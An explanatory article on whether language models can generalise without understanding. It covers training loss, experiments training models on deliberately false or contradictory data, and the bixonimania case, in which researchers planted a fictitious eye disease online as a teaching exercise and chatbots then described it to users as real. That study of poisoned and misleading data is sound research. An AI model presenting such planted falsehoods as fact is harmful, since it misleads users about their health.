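# Generalisation without understanding in language models

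## The claim that generalising does not require understanding

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these models, and they often correctly answer questions that nobody had written down before. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) gives an example from Keyon Vafa, a researcher who tests what such models understand. If someone wants to balance a marble on top of a beach ball, on top of a stove pot, on top of grass, in what order should they put the objects down? Vafa said that a language model answers this correctly, although the question was presumably absent from its training text.

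In machine learning, generalisation means correct or consistent performance on cases that the training text did not contain. Critics argue that it does not require understanding, in the sense of a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. A model that correctly answers a new question about a marble, for example, seems to have some grasp of weight and of things that roll. Critics reply that the model has only achieved a good fit, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to words closely match its training text, and that a good fit can carry over to new questions without any understanding.

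One argument for the critics' view is based on what a model would learn from false text. Suppose that the textbooks, websites and medical advice in the training text had all repeatedly stated that every human being has two hearts. A model trained on this text would say that humans have two hearts, and it would use that number in other answers. If asked how many hearts there are in a room of five people, it would answer ten, even if its training text never mentioned such a room. It might also explain how a doctor listens to each heart in turn. This example is hypothetical, but researchers have trained models on other false claims and measured how far the models' answers followed them.

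The argument is that nothing in training compares the text with a human body. The model adjusts to whatever the text contains, so it gets from two hearts each to ten in the room in the same way as it correctly gets from one heart each to five. On this argument, a person who understood the circulation would have had trouble accepting the second heart. The right half of the heart pumps blood through the lungs and the left half pumps it through the rest of the body, so a second heart would have to connect to those vessels and take over some of the work. If a model can absorb the false claim and extend it to new cases without meeting that difficulty, then extending claims to new cases does not take understanding.

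The claim that generalisation can occur without understanding is easily confused with the much stronger claim that language models do not understand what they write about. The first claim implies only that a correct answer to a new question does not settle whether the model understands. Similarly, the fact that some students pass an exam by copying shows that a pass does not guarantee knowledge of the subject, but not that everyone who passed had copied.

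### What a language model is

As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debate, a language model is an artificial neural network: layers of simple units, joined by connections that each carry a numerical weight. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the tokens before it:

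P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

To produce text, the program picks a probable next token, adds it to the end and repeats the computation on the longer sequence.

During training, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with the token that actually came next and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. It repeats this across billions of examples. In ordinary text, the words "the number of hearts in the human body is" are nearly always followed by "one", so training raises the probability of "one". Training on the two-hearts text would raise the probability of "two" in the same way.

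Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a collection of websites, books and articles that often contains trillions of words. The pretrained network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers adapt it to conversation by finetuning it (training it further) on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. They typically start with sample questions and answers, then use answers that people have ranked to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

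In the second stage, people who rank answers for honesty can correct an error learned from the pretraining text. The two-hearts example therefore works for a finished chatbot only if the raters also believe in two hearts, or if the subject never comes up.

### Memorising, fitting and generalising

A model can fit its training text by memorising passages and reproducing them. It can also learn a regularity that covers many passages and yields answers for cases outside the text. A model that had memorised everything and a model that had found the regularities might fit the training text equally well and perform differently only on new cases.

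Language models memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner point to evidence that the models also produce text absent from their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. Models therefore do more than retrieve stored text, and the two-hearts argument does not assume otherwise. A model that had only stored the sentence "human beings have two hearts" could not apply it to the room of five people.

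More careful sceptics grant that models go beyond stored sentences but question how far. Statisticians call it interpolation when a new case closely resembles the training examples, and extrapolation when the training data give little or no support for it. The room of five people is a case of interpolation, because any large body of text contains many sums of the same form about eyes, wheels and legs. Working out what happens to a patient's blood pressure when one of two hearts stops would be harder if the false textbooks never discussed it. Sceptics hold that language models largely succeed at interpolation but do not extrapolate reliably, and they cite cases in which a superficial change to a task's wording makes performance collapse. Such failures are good evidence that a correct answer can come from familiarity with a type of question. They are weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability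 being tested, because a system can also fail for unrelated reasons, as Millière and Buckner add.

Developers train the model to predict the next token, but it does not follow that it does nothing else and therefore cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out posttraining, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and nobody infers from this that humans cannot do algebra. The two-hearts argument is better because it rests on a prediction about behaviour that could turn out to be wrong, namely that a model would take up a false claim and extend it.

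### What "understanding" could mean for a machine

So far, "understanding" has meant a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. Most philosophers would accept this as a start but disagree about what the grasp consists in. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), who come from cognitive science, philosophy and computer science, set out the options in *Machine understanding*. They defend no single account, but want people who argue about machine understanding to state which one they are using.

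They begin with the form of the question, "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what it may or may not understand. S can be a class of systems, such as language models in general, one trained model, that model with tools such as web search, or a model and its human user together. The choice of S matters for the two-hearts example. The claim that training would absorb any text is about the class and its method of learning. The claim that a particular chatbot does not understand the human body is about one trained model, which learned from mostly accurate text and answers that people have one heart, so the first claim does not establish the second without further argument.

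The choice of T matters just as much. A model might get the number of hearts wrong and still correctly explain how valves keep blood from flowing backwards, or the reverse. Understanding also comes in degrees, so "the human body" is probably too broad a subject for a yes-or-no answer.

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two main families. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside, such as a representation of how things depend on one another. AI researchers often speak here of a world model, an internal representation whose structure matches that of the thing it represents. Somebody who holds this view will learn little from the answer "ten" and will want to know whether anything inside the model connects the number of hearts with blood flow, the pulse and the space in the chest. It is difficult to say which internal properties count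 and to detect them reliably. A system might also have the right contents but not use them. If a person constantly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation, we would hesitate to credit them with understanding it, even if a scan showed that their brain encoded the law.

On an ability-based account, understanding is what a system can do across a range of cases. Philosophers have proposed abilities such as making predictions, solving problems and answering questions of the form "what if things had been different?". Chen and colleagues trace the idea back to Wittgenstein, who held that a word's meaning lies in its use, so a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word properly in different contexts. The account suits AI researchers, who mostly judge systems by benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Its weakness is that a limited number of correct answers may not show a general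 ability, because a system can do well on a familiar benchmark and struggle once the questions change slightly.

Either account can add further requirements, such as that the system's contents or abilities came about through a suitable causal connection with the thing it understands. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". This is a label for strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. In the two-hearts case, real human hearts are among the causes of ordinary medical text, because anatomists opened bodies and wrote down what they found. The false text about everyone having two hearts has no such origin. Anyone who accepts the requirement can therefore treat the two models differently, although the same procedure produced both. Many critics would deny that there is a suitable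 connection even in the ordinary case, because they think a link through other people's writing is not enough without senses or an intention to communicate.

The other possible requirement is subjective experience. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she means that the girl has not yet felt it. Experience seems most relevant to understanding other people, and much less relevant to counting hearts. If all understanding required experience, the two-hearts example would be irrelevant, because a model's answers, true or false, would not show whether it had any.

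### Two predictors of falling objects

Chen and colleagues use a small invented case to show how people can agree on every test result and still disagree about understanding. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of observations: so far in one second, so far in two, and so on. EQUATION computes the distance from a formula,

d = 0.5 × g × t²

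where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres. On the same test, LOOK-UP returns the correct distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. The formula does worse because it ignores air friction, which slows real objects and whose effect is already present in the measurements.

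Two imaginary scientists look at these scores. Dr Benchmark holds that performance on the test at least partly constitutes understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode holds that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding. She looks inside both systems, finds that EQUATION captures how distance depends on time and that LOOK-UP's table doesn't state this relationship, and concludes that EQUATION understands better. Running the test again would not settle their disagreement, because both read the scores correctly but differ over whether a score is part of understanding or only evidence of it.

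But an ability-based account does not commit us to Dr Benchmark's view. If both systems are asked about 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has no entry to return. A person who wanted predictions for the Moon could put a smaller g into the formula, while the table would need a new set of measurements. Once the test includes new cases, someone who cares only about abilities can also rank EQUATION higher. Generalisation matters so much in the debate because testing for it is the usual way to detect a look-up table from its behaviour alone. The two-hearts argument is an objection to this use of generalisation.

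The additional requirements help less with this pair. If the table holds real measurements, LOOK-UP has a direct causal link to falling objects, but crediting it with understanding gravity would still be generous. Chen and colleagues do not specify EQUATION's history. Subjective experience does not distinguish the two systems.

A third predictor, not part of their example, is closer to the two hearts. Suppose someone doubles every distance in a table of frictionless falls, and a program then searches the table for a rule. It will find d = g × t², which gives 39.2 metres for two seconds and about 61 metres for 2.5 seconds, a time not in the table. The program generalises perfectly to the doubled data but gives the wrong distance for every real object. Its rule still correctly implies that a falling object covers four times the distance in twice the time.

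Whether this program understands falling objects a little or not at all depends partly on whether understanding has to be accurate, and philosophers disagree about that. Some point out that scientists learn a great deal from idealisations such as the frictionless plane, which are strictly false. Others reply that the false part of an idealisation never helps. A two-hearts model raises the same difficulty. It might have most of the relations between heart, lungs and blood right and one number wrong, or it might have no such relations, and it could answer "ten" in either case.

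### Older forms of the idea

Philosophers were arguing about competent machines that understand nothing long before anyone built a language model. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, though he knows no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, work outside the room, and still not understand a word of Chinese.

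A year later Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that stores every sensible conversation short enough to type in an hour. After each remark, it finds the stored conversations that match the one so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every line in advance.

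The phrase "competence without comprehension" is Daniel Dennett's. His 2012 Atlantic essay *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* credits Darwin and Turing with discovering that a process can design organisms, or do arithmetic, without understanding either. Tufts Now's *Why are there minds* (2017) adds his favourite animal example, the Australian cathedral termite, whose colonies build structures that regulate temperature and gases although no termite knows it. Dennett thinks that enough competences, combined in the right way, amount to comprehension by degrees, with no sharp line where real comprehension begins, so he does not infer that machines cannot understand.

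These older arguments support the two-hearts argument less than one might expect. Block's machine is a vast LOOK-UP and never generalises, whereas the model that answers "ten" does. Millière and Buckner say that language models are not literally machines of Block's kind, and Block himself allows that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and problem-solving would have an intelligence of its own. A later critic, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes even the lesson Block drew, and argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Searle's conclusion covers every possible program. He would not change his mind even if a model objected to the second heart and explained exactly what was wrong with it, so the example adds nothing to his case. Dennett's termites support the modest conclusion that competence can exist without comprehension,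 but on his view it would be a mistake to expect a clear verdict on any particular model.

### What the argument leaves open

Much of the two-hearts argument rests on factual assumptions. One is that training rewards agreement with the text whether or not the text is true, which may fail when false statements contradict each other or the rest of the text. The argument also depends on how systems in public use respond to false anatomy and invented diseases, and on whether a model that generalises contains something like the table, something like the formula, or a mixture. Even if the critics are right about all of this, accepting two hearts may not show a lack of understanding, since a person who had read only the false textbooks might accept them too. In that case, the dispute needs a test on which a system that understands the circulation and one that merely fits the text would give different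 answers.

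## What training on text rewards, and when it favours the truth

Each change to the weights in pretraining serves to lower a single number called the loss. It is the average, over all tokens in the training text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens. A token with a predicted probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.693, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.605. (The logarithms are natural ones, and the unit is called a nat.) The formula contains only the text and the network's probabilities, so a false sentence counts in the same way as a true one.

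### Nine hundred sentences against one hundred

Suppose that the training text contains 1,000 sentences on the number of human hearts, of which 900 say "one" and 100 say "two", and that the network has no way to tell which kind of sentence it is completing. It has to give "one" the same probability p every time, and "two" gets the rest. The average loss on that word is

loss(p) = −0.9 × log p − 0.1 × log(1 − p)

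A model that matches the frequencies, with p = 0.9, has a loss of 0.325 nats. A model that gives the truth a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.470. Its loss is about 0.1 nats lower on each true sentence but 2.3 nats higher on each false one. A model that gave the truth a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to a word that does occur.

With 900 sentences for "two" and 100 for "one", the best model would give "two" a probability p of 0.9. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), and only p = 0.9 satisfies this. The same holds for any number of possible continuations, and *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, includes a short proof. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that lowering the loss amounts to lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities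 are from the frequencies in the data. No model can get a loss below 0.325 here, and the remaining 0.14 or so of the second model's loss is this divergence.

Pretrained models often come close to this ideal. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities agreed well with how often its answers were right after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a form of posttraining. They explain the agreement after pretraining by noting that if a model could lower its loss by scaling a group of its probabilities up or down, training would tend to make that change. They also note that pretrained models can repeat factual errors from their training text, and that posttraining reduces some of these, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

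Even accurate training text would not prevent all errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Training rewards a plausible date over an unlikely one even when neither is correct.

How often a false claim appears in the output also depends on how the program picks tokens. If it always picks the most probable token, the model in the example answers "one" every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model answers "two" about one time in ten. Always picking the most probable token can therefore keep a minority false claim out of the output, but it makes a majority false claim the standard answer.

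### What the rest of the text adds

The calculation assumed that the network could not tell true sentences from false ones, but real text contains clues. If all 100 false sentences came from one website with a recognisable style, a model that learned that style could give "two" a probability near 1 on that website and "one" a probability near 1 elsewhere. Its loss would be close to zero, so training would reward it both for distinguishing the reliable source from the unreliable one and for repeating the falsehood when predicting text from the unreliable one.

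Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that this happens widely, because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of news articles, annotators had labelled 2.09% of the events as certainly false. If these events were spread at random, two events from the same article would both have the label about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This evidence is fairly weak, because these labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly denies two rumours would therefore count as containing two false events.

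The theoretical argument doesn't depend on the news articles. Suppose that each document makes two statements, which are either both correct or both random. A model that can use the first statement to classify the document as reliable or unreliable will predict the second one better. The improvement is greatest when half the documents are reliable, where it approaches 0.693 nats on the second answer. In this setting, however, "correct" means only the answer that occurs most often for a given subject. If the text nearly always said that humans have two hearts, a statement that a person has one heart would count as a sign of an unreliable document.

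The calculation also left out what other text implies about the number of hearts. Some passages describe doctors matching one pulse to one heartbeat, surgeons stopping the heart while a machine pumps the blood, or patients waiting for a transplant because their own heart is failing. The network uses the same weights to predict all of these passages, so learning to predict them may also make "one" more probable in a sentence that states the number of hearts.

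It is hard to say how strong this pressure would be. It would not move the minimum for the 1,000 sentences, which stays at 0.9 for a network that can learn them exactly. It would matter more if the network was too small to store the exceptions or had seen too few of them. Its effect would also depend on how much of the other text was false. If somebody changed only the number, most of the medical literature would still describe a body with one heart. If they also rewrote the literature so that nurses checked two pulses and transplant surgeons asked which heart had failed, the same pressure would favour "two".

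### Fitting without generalising

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the classic demonstration that a network can fit its training data by memorising alone, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took a standard set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes and replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog". This left no regularity to learn, but a network with about 1.6 million weights still learned to give all 50,000 pictures their random labels. On new pictures it was right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted the training pictures perfectly, but it was right on 86% to 89% of new ones, depending on the settings.

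The result held at a larger scale, where a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels on about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on true ones.

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels, which is closer to training on text that contains errors. The networks again fitted every label, but their accuracy on new pictures fell gradually as the proportion of false labels rose. They had memorised the errors and still learned from the correct labels what a ship looks like. Researchers still debate why the same networks generalise so well on real data, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the random-label result.

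Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise it. Developers can also measure the loss on text the model has never seen, and a low loss there rules out pure memorising. But it doesn't determine how the model will behave on unusual questions, as Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues demonstrate in *Position* (2024) using an artificial language.

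Every string in this language is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab or aaabbb. It obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, on such strings. They then gave it beginnings that break the second rule, such as abaa, to see whether it would still follow the first rule and complete the string as abaabb. The loss does not depend on how the model continues these beginnings, because they never occur in the language.

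The trained model kept the numbers equal in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained one never did. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra objective that either encouraged or discouraged this behaviour. All three reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings, but they kept the numbers equal at very different rates. Reizinger and colleagues therefore attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network's design and training algorithm to produce some solutions rather than others.

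In natural language, few questions are strictly impossible, but many are very rare. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for these rare questions. If one model can learn a new task from a long series of examples in its prompt, one can construct another model that has almost the same loss but cannot do this. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) adds that, in the worst case, a small loss does little to constrain what a model writes in long passages.

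Suppose that the two-hearts textbooks never discuss what happens when one heart stops. One model might answer that the other heart has to take over. A second might reproduce the usual description of cardiac arrest, in which the patient collapses within seconds. If the question is rare enough, the two models could have practically the same loss, so knowing that training rewards only a good fit doesn't tell us which one it will produce. The loss therefore can't establish either the two-hearts argument's conclusion that a model has only learned to say "two" or its opponents' conclusion that the model has worked out what a second heart would do.

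### A corpus that contradicts itself

Language models tend to give correct answers even though the text they are trained on contains many errors. One explanation is that the correct answer is usually the most common one in the text. Another is that training favours correct answers even when incorrect ones are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tests the second explanation by training models from scratch on text in which correct and incorrect answers are equally common.

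His main corpus, or collection of training text, contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. The expression 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, which correctly simplifies to 2x + 15, might become 2x + 11, and the next problem might go wrong in an unrelated way. In another version, the errors are coherent, meaning that the wrong solutions to each type of problem all follow the same false rule. Such a rule might multiply only the first term in a bracket, which turns 3 × (2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and gives the answer 2x + 5.

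A simple way to measure a model's preference is to compare the probabilities it gives to the correct solution and one wrong solution. Krestnikov argues that this test is biased when the error can take many forms. Suppose that half of all sentences on the subject gave the number of human hearts as one, and the other half were divided equally among ten false numbers. A model that matched these frequencies would give "one" a probability of 0.5 and each false number 0.05. The true answer would be ten times as probable as any single false answer, although the model gave the false answers the same total probability as the true one.

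To avoid this, he adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

In the example with ten false numbers, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that only reproduces the frequencies of the main corpus scores 50%, however many forms the error can take. A higher score means the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency justifies.

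Krestnikov trained models of four sizes, each with four different random starting points. The average shares of the correct solution were:

| Parameters (weights) in the model | Random errors | Coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest model favoured the correct solution over random errors by nine points. The simpler comparison with a single wrong solution would have suggested a much stronger preference, because the correct solution was more probable in 87.4% of pairs.

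The low figures for small models do not mean that they preferred random errors, because a small model gives some probability to wrong solutions absent from its training data, and the sum in the formula includes them all. Krestnikov estimated this effect by training models on a related error-free corpus, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, so a small preference for the truth could go unnoticed in the smallest models. On a second corpus, in which each problem came with either a correct or a wrong solution, the preference was present at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

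When the errors were coherent, no model favoured the correct solution. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions, the models favoured the errors. In an experiment with the smallest models, the false solution was rated more probable in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training text was false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% was false. Random errors had to be far more numerous to have a similar effect. With four different random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected if it had matched the frequencies in the text.

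Krestnikov also had the models write out their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and models trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. Part of this gap could arise without any preference for the truth. The program picked the most probable token at each step, and when false answers divide their probability among many forms, the correct answer can be the most probable one even if its probability is below half.

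A perfect fit to the corpus would give a share of 50%, so the nine-point advantage against random errors departs from what the loss rewards. It must come from the way the network learns, as did the equal numbers of a's and b's in the experiment by Reizinger and colleagues. Compression is an attractive explanation. A network can solve thousands of problems with one correct method but has to store each random error separately, so with limited capacity it might learn the method and not the errors. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one, so it would not have this disadvantage.

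### What makes an error hard to filter

Krestnikov tried to confirm the compression explanation with two experiments, and neither did. In one, he replaced the single false rule with two, three, five or ten, and picked one at random for each problem. This makes the false answers harder to compress, so the correct solution should have gained. Its result in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 90%, but its share of the total probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The pairwise result therefore rose because the false answers' probability was split among more forms.

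The other experiment used a single false rule for multiplication, which added an offset to the correct product. The offsets came from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. Longer tables take more memory, yet the share at 86 million parameters did not rise with their length. It was 55.6% with one entry and 51.3% with 64. An early version of the paper presented the experiment with several rules as its main evidence for compression, but Krestnikov now withdraws that claim.

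The table with one entry was also an exception to the main result. It is a coherent error, because it adds the same number to the product in every problem, but the correct solution still had the larger share at every model size, with 55.6% in the largest models and 62.6% in the smallest. Training evidently does filter some coherent errors, though nobody yet knows which. Unlike the rules in the main corpus, this false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the different result.

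A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than length. The false answer was again the correct product plus an offset, this time from a table of ten. In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the offset, so a model could learn to predict the error. In a comparison corpus, the generator picked a wrong answer at random. Krestnikov scored both kinds of model against the same set of about 17 possible wrong answers, on problems absent from their training data. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% with random errors, five points above the neutral value, and 43.4% with predictable ones, seven points below it. Models of up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results. When the offset depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to learn, the share was about 49%.

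Compared with only the wrong answer that the rule selected, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability, so it would be too strong to say that these models came to prefer the predictable falsehood. Its low overall share came from the other wrong answers, and the models may simply have become less sure of the correct arithmetic. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at multiplication to begin with.

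These results come from one author's preprint, and nearly all concern generated mathematics. The largest models have about three billion parameters, far fewer than those behind public chatbots, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. A model of 413 million parameters with an older design barely showed the preference against random errors (51.2%), so the effect may depend partly on the type of network.

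The nearest thing to a test on ordinary writing used 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. Krestnikov replaced names, dates and similar details at random in one version and consistently in the other, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of true and consistently altered text, the models assigned the true paragraph a higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of new pairs, so they showed no preference for it. With random replacements the figure was about 70%, but this is weak evidence that they favoured the truth. Each paragraph had so many possible false versions that even a model with no preference for truth would have assigned the true one a higher probability in nearly every comparison.

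### Two hearts as a coherent error

Random errors in training text are spread across many false answers, so a program that picks the most probable answer will often pick the true one. Sufficiently large models also seem to give the true answer somewhat more probability than its frequency in the text would predict. If some writers carelessly stated that humans have two, five or eleven hearts, a model would probably still answer "one", even if those sentences together outnumbered the accurate ones.

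The claim that every human being has two hearts is a coherent error. Every false sentence gives the same number, so that number is as easy to predict as the true one. If the claim appeared in most of the text, we should expect a pretrained model to repeat it. This supports the first step of the two-hearts argument, that training rewards agreement with the text whether or not the text is true.

The evidence is less clear for a false claim surrounded by accurate text on the circulation. For the most part, only the correct solutions to the same problems contradicted Krestnikov's false rules. In one additional experiment, he added steps that checked results against other parts of mathematics. The correct solution then won 70.9% of pairwise comparisons in the smallest models, up from 47.2%, and 60.5% in the largest, up from 51.4%. These checks resemble the passages on pulses and transplants, which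 could likewise expose the claim of a second heart as false. But he did not compute the share for this experiment, so part of the gain may come from the bias in pairwise comparisons.

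## False anatomy and invented diseases in released systems

Krestnikov chose every document his models learned from. Outsiders rarely know what text a public chatbot learned from, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer. A chatbot's description of a nonexistent disease is direct evidence for the two-hearts argument only if the falsehood came from the training text.

### Three routes to a false answer

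Suppose a chatbot advises a user to have both hearts checked. It may have learned the claim that people have two hearts from training text that repeated it often. It may instead have searched the web and found a page about people with two hearts. Or the user may have asked why their second heart beats faster than their first, and the chatbot answered without questioning the premise.

Training changes the weights, which affects every later conversation. A web search only adds to the input, where the program places passages copied from the pages it finds before the answer. The user's prompt is also part of the input, so neither a false page found by search nor a false prompt changes the weights.

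The two-hearts argument is about repetition in training, so only falsehoods that come from the weights bear on it directly. A chatbot can also pick up a false claim from a single web page it reads while answering, even if all its training text was accurate. Failing to object to a page or question about a second heart may suggest that a chatbot doesn't understand the circulation, but it could have other causes. For example, posttraining may have rewarded the chatbot for giving helpful answers based on whatever text it receives.

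### Bixonimania

The best-known case of a chatbot describing a nonexistent disease began as a teaching project. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts about it on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, a website for research that has not been peer-reviewed.

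In Scientific American's interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she had invented a researcher and a university to make the claim look credible. She also left many signs that the work was fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". She chose the word "bixonimania" so that any doctor would notice the problem, since "mania" is a psychiatric term and no eye condition has such a name.

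The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a program that detects the disease from pictures of eyelids with 92% accuracy, and in the next sentence calls this an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". It calls its participants "fictional individuals", and its conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature". The paper thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on board the USS Enterprise, and credits funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), appeared ten days later under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. Its title refers to a clinical trial "with an r-BS design".

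The abstract of the first preprint contains another clue, which takes some physics to spot. It gives the wavelengths of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, but that range runs roughly from green to red.

Chatbots were soon describing the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine recounts that in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. One chatbot put its frequency at one in 90,000 people, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. The same figure appears in the abstract of the first preprint.

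When someone only described the symptoms, the chatbots suggested other conditions before bixonimania. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she mentioned pink eyelids, they first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out, said that she spent a lot of time in front of screens and mentioned blue-light glasses. Bixonimania eventually came up after several other conditions.

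The disease also reached the medical literature. In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) reported in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* that, among 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, those with more severe circles spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this finding, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint.

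The article was in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, for sixteen months. Cureus retracted it on 30 March 2026, after Nature asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, as the reason and adds that the authors disagree with the decision. It does not explain how the reference to the fictitious disease got into the article.

Nature published Chris Stokel-Walker's report on the experiment on 7 April 2026, and the preprint server withdrew the second paper three days later. Chatbots were still giving inconsistent answers while Nature was preparing the report. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT described bixonimania in March 2026 as probably made up, fringe or pseudoscientific, but treated it as real a few days later. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nature that the company's technology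 had become better at giving accurate medical information.

Straight Arrow News ran a small retest after Nature's report. Its journalists asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes, and none mentioned bixonimania. When the journalists asked directly whether the symptoms could be bixonimania, all three answered that it was not a real disease.

### How the disease reached the chatbots

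According to Osmanovic Thunström, the chatbots learned about bixonimania in training. She points to Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected web text since 2007 and whose collection developers use in pretraining. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, also attributes the answers partly to training data, but gives no evidence that would rule out a web search.

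The dates make this unlikely for the earliest answers. The Greek newspaper ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ, in *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024. Osmanovic Thunström's team submitted the first preprint on 15 April, and it went online on 26 April. Copilot therefore cannot have taken its answer from either preprint, and the first blog post was only about four weeks old. A blog post normally takes months to affect a released model's weights, because someone has to collect the page and the developers have to prepare the data, then train, test and release the model. However, Copilot was connected to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and could have used a new page as soon as Bing had indexed it.

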